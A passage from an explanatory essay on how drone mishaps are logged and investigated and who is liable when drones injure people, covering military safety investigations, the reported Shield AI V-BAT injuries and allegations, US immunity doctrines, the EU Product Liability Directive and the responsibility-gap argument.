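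American workplace law requires private employers to report a worker's death within eight hours, and a worker's amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital within 24 hours. These rules don't cover a trapped resident. British employers must also report some work-related accidents that send members of the public to hospital, so a British fire service would probably have to report the injury to the man under the ceiling.

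The US Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) requires the military services to investigate and record mishaps, and to send new data to a central system within five working days. It also directs them to use lessons from past mishaps when they develop new equipment. But the services sort mishaps by injury and cost, and under thresholds introduced in 2019 the lowest cost category starts at $25,000. If a cheap quadcopter crashes without hurting anyone, the damage can fall below that amount, even when the same fault would have injured someone in an occupied room.

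### Why the military investigates twice

After a serious mishap, an American service may run two separate investigations. The safety investigation is meant only to prevent future mishaps. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military does not use those witnesses' statements to discipline them or pay claims. The legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and public release.

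Safety investigations are kept separate from those that assign blame because people hide mistakes when the truth could cost them their job. An operator who was looking at a phone when the drone drifted towards a casualty may admit it to a safety investigator, and the service can then change how it trains operators. If that admission could appear in court, the operator would have good reason to say the screen froze. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* explains that the Pentagon created the limited-use investigation after it saw that investigating mishaps made them rarer and less severe.

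Because of this secrecy, injured people may never see the most candid account of what went wrong. American courts have limited it a little. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), an airman hurt in a bomber crash wanted the Air Force's report for a lawsuit against a manufacturer. The court protected confidential statements and the investigators' deliberations, but not the mechanics' factual findings. By the same reasoning, a drone's flight log should be available to both investigations because it is a factual record, although the military can still classify it.

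The legal report is often public after an accident with a large drone. In *MQ-9A Accident Report Released*, Air Force Materiel Command announced the cause of a 2023 accident in which a contract employee walked into the turning propeller of a parked drone and died. Flight Test Safety's *Accident Investigation Board Results From a MQ 9 Fatality Mishap*, a briefing for test crews on a fatal MQ-9 accident, uses only public documents, not the safety investigation. An indoor quadcopter is so cheap that its loss would seldom lead to a public report unless someone died or was seriously injured.

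### What a flight log has to record

Most drones record their estimated position, their motor speeds and the commands they receive. These records are enough to show that a drone hit a wall, but often not why it did. Investigators need to know whether the operator made a mistake, the software failed, or no drone of that type could have handled the building.

| Explanation | What the log would show | What investigators need besides the log |
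|---|---|---|
| Operator error | The drone worked and the screen showed the danger in time, but the operator gave a wrong command or none | Training records, and whether a busy person would have noticed the warning |
| Software fault | The raw sensor readings contained the obstacle, but the map or planner left it out | The software version and the maker's earlier test results |
| Impossible environment | No sensor registered the obstacle, or there was no safe place to land | An inspection of the building, and the limits the maker had set for its use |

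The second row is the most demanding because it requires raw sensor data. If the log contains only the finished map, a pole that the software erased looks the same as a pole that the lidar never detected. With the raw readings, engineers can replay the flight on a computer, change one part of the software and see whether the drone would still have hit the pole.

Uncompressed pictures take up most of the recorder's space. A one-megapixel black-and-white camera that takes 20 pictures a second produces about 12 gigabytes in ten minutes, and 15 such cameras produce 180. Two hundred other readings, such as speed and battery level, recorded 100 times a second, add only about 48 megabytes. A designer could keep all of these readings and only the last 30 seconds of uncompressed pictures, which take up 9 gigabytes for all 15 cameras. Compression would save more space but might remove the faint reflection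 that showed a pane of glass. The recorder should also have its own storage, because a full disk made Nova 2's software freeze for a second at a time.

When the link is lost, investigators need the ground station's log to show when the operator pressed stop and the drone's log to show whether the command arrived. The two clocks have to agree, because a one-second mismatch could make a late command look timely. The ground log should also store what was on the operator's screen. The pilot in Georgia had missed the drone's warnings, and even a log of the screen can show only that a warning appeared, not that the operator read it.

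Investigators may also never recover the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap* reports that an MQ-9's propeller came off in December 2024. The Air Force could not establish why the part holding it had failed, because the wreckage stayed in the sea. A drone under a collapsed floor may be just as hard to reach. If it sent a 100-byte status message every second while it had a link, the messages would fit into the 1 kilobit-a-second channel, which can work through more walls than video can. The team would then at least have a record until the link dropped.

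For the drone that landed on the trapped man, the decisive log entries would be when the link failed, which fallback behaviour was then in force and who had chosen it, what the downward-facing sensors registered, and whether the software had checked for a person before descending. The buyer should also be able to read the log without the maker's help, because the maker may be at fault.

### The V-BAT injuries

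The best-documented dispute about a drone maker's safety record concerns the V-BAT, a large outdoor reconnaissance drone made by Shield AI, the company that also made Nova. The V-BAT takes off and lands upright on its tail. It can fly for up to 11 hours and carry about 18 kilograms, according to company figures in the UK Defence Journal. The dispute shows what happens when a maker, its customers and its employees disagree about a mishap, though the V-BAT's crash rate can't be used to estimate how often an indoor quadcopter crashes.

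In April 2024, a V-BAT tipped over during a test with the US Navy. A service member rushed to catch it, accidentally grabbed the propeller and lost the tops of three fingers. Mathews obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation through a records request, with most of the findings blacked out. According to the readable parts, Shield AI's preflight briefing packet lacked sufficient emergency instructions, and its training for a tip-over included no practical exercises. It took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services because of poor signal. Shield AI says a qualified employee gave medical care on the spot and then arranged transport at once.

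The Navy found weaknesses in a briefing document and a training course. A flight log alone could have supported a verdict of operator error, since it would have shown the drone tipping and the propeller turning, and the service member did reach for the drone. Ryan Tseng, then chief executive, called the accident a "Swiss cheese situation", meaning that several safeguards failed at the same moment.

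The military grounded V-BATs for two weeks. Shield AI added a warning on the duct around the propeller, new landing gear and hands-on training, and later made it possible to launch and land the drone without anyone's help. Its finance chief told CFO Dive that the company had since passed two government safety audits, and strongly disagreed that it had overlooked safety. He also said contractor-operated V-BATs were fully ready for missions 98.6% of the time, but that figure measures availability, not how often they crash or hurt someone.

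On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and broke a third during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas. Jeans's Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military*, published that June, reported that the official had two operations to reattach her severed fingers, got worse, and was still in a military hospital on 25 May. Shield AI said the injury resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not name the procedure. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault. DroneXL (2026) noted that the company gave this explanation before its customer had finished investigating.

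A procedure violation and a design defect can contribute to the same injury. Courts often ask whether the maker should have expected people to break the rule, and Shield AI knew from the accident two years earlier that someone near a V-BAT might reach into the propeller. But the redesigned drone no longer needed anyone to hold it, so the company has a stronger case if the injured woman approached it against clear instructions. Knowing why her hand was near the propeller would settle most of the question of responsibility, but no findings from Romania's investigation appear to be public yet.

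### Ten mishaps or fifty

Jeans also reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that crashes during testing and training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet over 18 months. In February 2026 the company paused flights for several weeks after a series of crashes, one of which started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres in Texas.

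Shield AI did not comment on those losses. It said its customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. DroneXL notes that the counts of losses and mishaps can both be true, because the first covers the company's own fleet and the second covers customers.

The 50 losses in Shield AI's internal fleet are substantial even relative to the company's flight hours. If the 18,000 hours include that fleet, the losses come to at least one for every 360 hours flown. The real rate would be higher, because the hours go back to 2019 and the losses cover only a year and a half. Some losses are expected in testing, and crashes over empty land may prevent later ones among customers. No rate can be calculated for the 10 customer mishaps, because Shield AI has not said how many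 hours those customers flew or what it counts as a mishap.

At least three employees who had raised safety concerns were fired or left during the same 18 months, according to Jeans. One of them, former product manager Jacob Miller, filed a whistleblower complaint and a lawsuit in May 2026. He alleges that Shield AI removed or falsified data in internal mishap reports to help win military contracts, and that it told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously while a person was piloting it. Shield AI says the claims lack merit and that it will fight them.

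Miller says in the lawsuit that he sat on the company's Mishap Review Board, which oversees investigations into crashes and injuries, until the company removed him for complaining about safety (Claims Journal, 2026). He also says that a pilot's child was hurt in July 2025 when the pilot swerved to avoid a V-BAT, and that the company refused to report it. Two people told Reuters about the same near-collision, in which the drone failed to detect a small plane during a test of that ability. They confirmed that a child was aboard, but the account of the injury comes from the lawsuit.

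Investigators could test several of these claims using unaltered flight logs. A log that records each switch between manual and automatic control would show whether a pilot or the software was flying the drone in front of the Greek officers. Manufacturers could make later edits detectable by calculating a digital fingerprint of each log right after the flight and giving it to the customer. Changing a single digit in the log would change the fingerprint. For now, outsiders may be able to see the original reports only through the court cases, and no ruling on Miller's allegations appears to be public.

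### When a soldier is hurt

An injured American service member usually cannot sue the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred claims for injuries that arise "incident to service", which would include a drone falling on a soldier during a raid or an exercise. A suit against the commander or operator personally would fail for much the same reason. The soldier receives military medical care and disability benefits whether or not anyone was negligent.

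The soldier can still sue the manufacturer, but military suppliers have a defence that ordinary companies lack. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A supplier is not liable for a dangerous design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

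This defence would be weaker for many indoor drones. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. That official has not chosen the hatch, so the maker cannot say it was following the government's design. Similarly, an army unit that buys a standard quadcopter has not chosen the propeller guards or the landing software. A maker that built the drone to detailed army specifications would be better protected, unless it knew of a fault and did not disclose it. If a court found that mishap reports had been scrubbed, the maker would have more difficulty meeting the third condition.

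Mathews reports that Shield AI operates the V-BAT itself under nearly all its contracts with the US military, so the company can be answerable for training and flying as well as design.

Civilians hurt by American forces abroad have fewer options. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise in foreign countries and claims that arise from combat in wartime. The military can pay some claims for accidents outside combat and make voluntary payments to people harmed in combat, but a family cannot sue to obtain either.

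### When a resident is hurt

A resident who sues a city fire service or police department in the United States normally has to prove negligence. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the chance of an injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

$$B < PL$$

Suppose a drone hits someone once in 2,000 flights and the average injury costs $50,000. The expected loss is $25 per flight. A $600 propeller cage that lasts 100 flights costs $6 per flight. If it prevents half the harm, it saves $12.50 per flight, so the city should have fitted it. The city could object that the cage shortens every flight by a fifth and leaves rooms unsearched. The resident would still have to show that a cage would have prevented their injury.

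Proving negligence may not be enough to win a claim, because public bodies have immunity that each state waives differently. Texas allows claims for injuries caused by its cities' motor-driven equipment, up to $250,000 per person. But it generally excludes emergency responses that broke no law and were not reckless. A badly judged landing during a fire would probably fall under that exclusion, even if the man lost his eye.

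Police officers sued for violating the Constitution have another protection, called qualified immunity. They are personally liable only if earlier law clearly established that what they did was illegal. Few courts have ruled on drones inside homes, so an officer could often argue that the law was unclear. Cities do not have this immunity, but the victim must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. Routinely sending untested drones into occupied homes could be such a policy.

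Qualified immunity may never come up after an accident. The Supreme Court has held that a police "seizure" requires an intentional act and that mere negligence does not violate the right to due process, so a drone that accidentally falls on someone usually leads to a negligence claim. A shooting based on a drone's report can lead to a constitutional claim, which can be worth far more, as the $10 million in settlements after the Kloepfer shooting suggests.

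A resident or an injured firefighter can also sue the manufacturer. The firefighter generally receives workers' compensation from the employer and in return cannot sue it for negligence. A manufacturer that sold the fire service a standard product would not normally have the contractor defence. American courts have not settled whether software sold separately counts as a product, which matters if one company made the aircraft and another made the software that chose where to land. Fire services should check their insurance, since many general liability policies exclude aircraft.

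### When the drone damages a building

If police break a window to get a drone inside, or their drone starts a battery fire, an innocent owner may have to pay for the damage. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but American courts disagree about whether that covers damage done during a police operation.

In June 2022, a jury awarded a Texas woman $59,656 after a SWAT team destroyed her home while pursuing a fugitive. A federal appeals court overturned the award, ruling that the police had needed to cause the damage in an emergency, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her case in November 2024. In November 2025, an appeals panel ruled that a Los Angeles business owner was not entitled to compensation for a wrecked print shop, and in April 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In May 2026, however, the Institute for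 Justice, a law firm that represents owners in such cases, announced that an appeals court had upheld a ruling that a city must compensate an innocent woman for her destroyed home.

Whether a property owner is compensated can depend on the state constitution. The Texas constitution requires the government to pay for property it damages or destroys, as well as property it takes. California's has similar wording, but the state's supreme court ruled in 1995 that it did not cover a shop that police had damaged while catching a suspect.

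These rulings concern deliberate damage. An owner whose window the police broke on purpose could rely on them, but an owner whose sofa caught fire after a drone crashed would probably have to prove negligence. Drones might reduce the total cost of damage, since a broken window costs less to repair than a house filled with tear gas costs to clean.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Lawyers argued about whether software by itself was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive defines software, including AI software, as a product, and lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the drone.

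The injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A defect in an autonomous drone could be very hard to prove. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as flight logs, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

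Makers remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they still control the software, for example by sending updates. They can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for a drone that missed a person lying on the floor or flew into glass, since researchers have documented both problems in published work.

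The directive exempts people who develop free software outside a business, but not a company that builds such software into a drone it sells. That matters because many drones use PX4, the open-source autopilot. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive has no general exemption for military products.

The directive does not cover a fire service's loss of its own drone, because only individuals can claim under it. It also does not cover the fire service's mistakes, which national law governs. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but dropped it in 2025. The man under the ceiling would therefore have a better claim in Europe if the landing software was defective than if the operator had chosen the wrong setting.

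### Whether anyone is to blame

Compensation does not answer the moral question. Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). For the drone that landed on the trapped man, the argument runs:

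1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it or prevented it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen this landing, because nobody can predict in detail what the software will do in an unfamiliar building.
3. Nobody could have prevented it, because the link had failed.
4. The drone is not to blame either, because a machine cannot understand what it did or suffer a punishment.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

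The second premise is the weakest. Radio links often fail behind concrete, people in burned buildings often lie on the floor, and detection software is poor at finding them. Anyone who programs a drone to land when it loses its link can therefore foresee that it may land on someone, even though nobody could have known that it would land on this man at this moment. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel because the driver chose to drive while exhausted, even though the driver could not control the car while asleep.

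The third premise fails for the same reason. The maker chose which fallback behaviours to offer and how to test them, a fire chief approved the drone for occupied buildings, and the operator chose the setting for this flight. They made these decisions while they still had control, so they remain answerable for them even though none of them could stop the descent.

One difficulty with this reply is that responsibility can be so divided that nobody did anything seriously wrong. The maker may have known that its software misses people on the floor but assumed that crews would choose a different fallback in occupied buildings, while the crew may have known that people would be on the floor but assumed that the software would detect them. Each assumption is understandable, but together they led to a drone coming down on a man's face. The best remedy is to make one named person responsible for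 asking the maker about such limits before the first flight.

Investigators may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors brought no charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a phone and deserved part of the blame, but the NTSB also criticised Uber's poor safety culture. A finding of "operator error" is convenient for the manufacturer, and it deserves particular scrutiny when the operator had three seconds to react or no link to the drone.

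### The landing on the survivor

How much blame there is for the landing, and who deserves it, depends on facts that a good log and a proper investigation could establish.

If the maker never tested how the drone lands after losing its link when a person is on the floor below, it took a foreseeable risk with other people's safety and deserves most of the blame. If the maker ran that test, found that the drone could not detect people under plaster dust, and told customers not to use automatic landing in occupied buildings, then whoever approved or chose that setting is responsible instead. An operator who followed the service's written procedure is much less to blame than the officer who wrote the procedure without reading the warning.

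Now suppose everyone took care. The maker tested the drone in thirty buildings, fitted a cage and programmed it to retreat towards the last good signal before landing. The chief read the test results, and the operator chose the right settings. Fire then blocked the way back, the battery ran low, and the drone came down on a man whom its sensors could not distinguish from the rubble. Nobody is to blame, as the responsibility-gap argument concludes, but autonomy did not create this kind of case. A firefighter who steps on a casualty hidden under debris may not be to blame either. The fire service still owes the man hit by the drone an explanation, and it seems fair that the public, who benefit from such searches, should pay for his treatment.

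The people who choose, test and approve the drone have the most power over the risk, but American law often makes them the hardest to sue. Federal agencies keep their immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement, which may include buying or deploying a particular drone, and a city can rely on its emergency exclusion. The man with the damaged eye may therefore be unable to get compensation from anyone, even though several people should answer for the landing.

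He would be even worse off if the drone had kept no usable log. A careless maker, a careless chief and a careful but unlucky team could then all tell him the same thing, that the link failed and the drone landed by itself.
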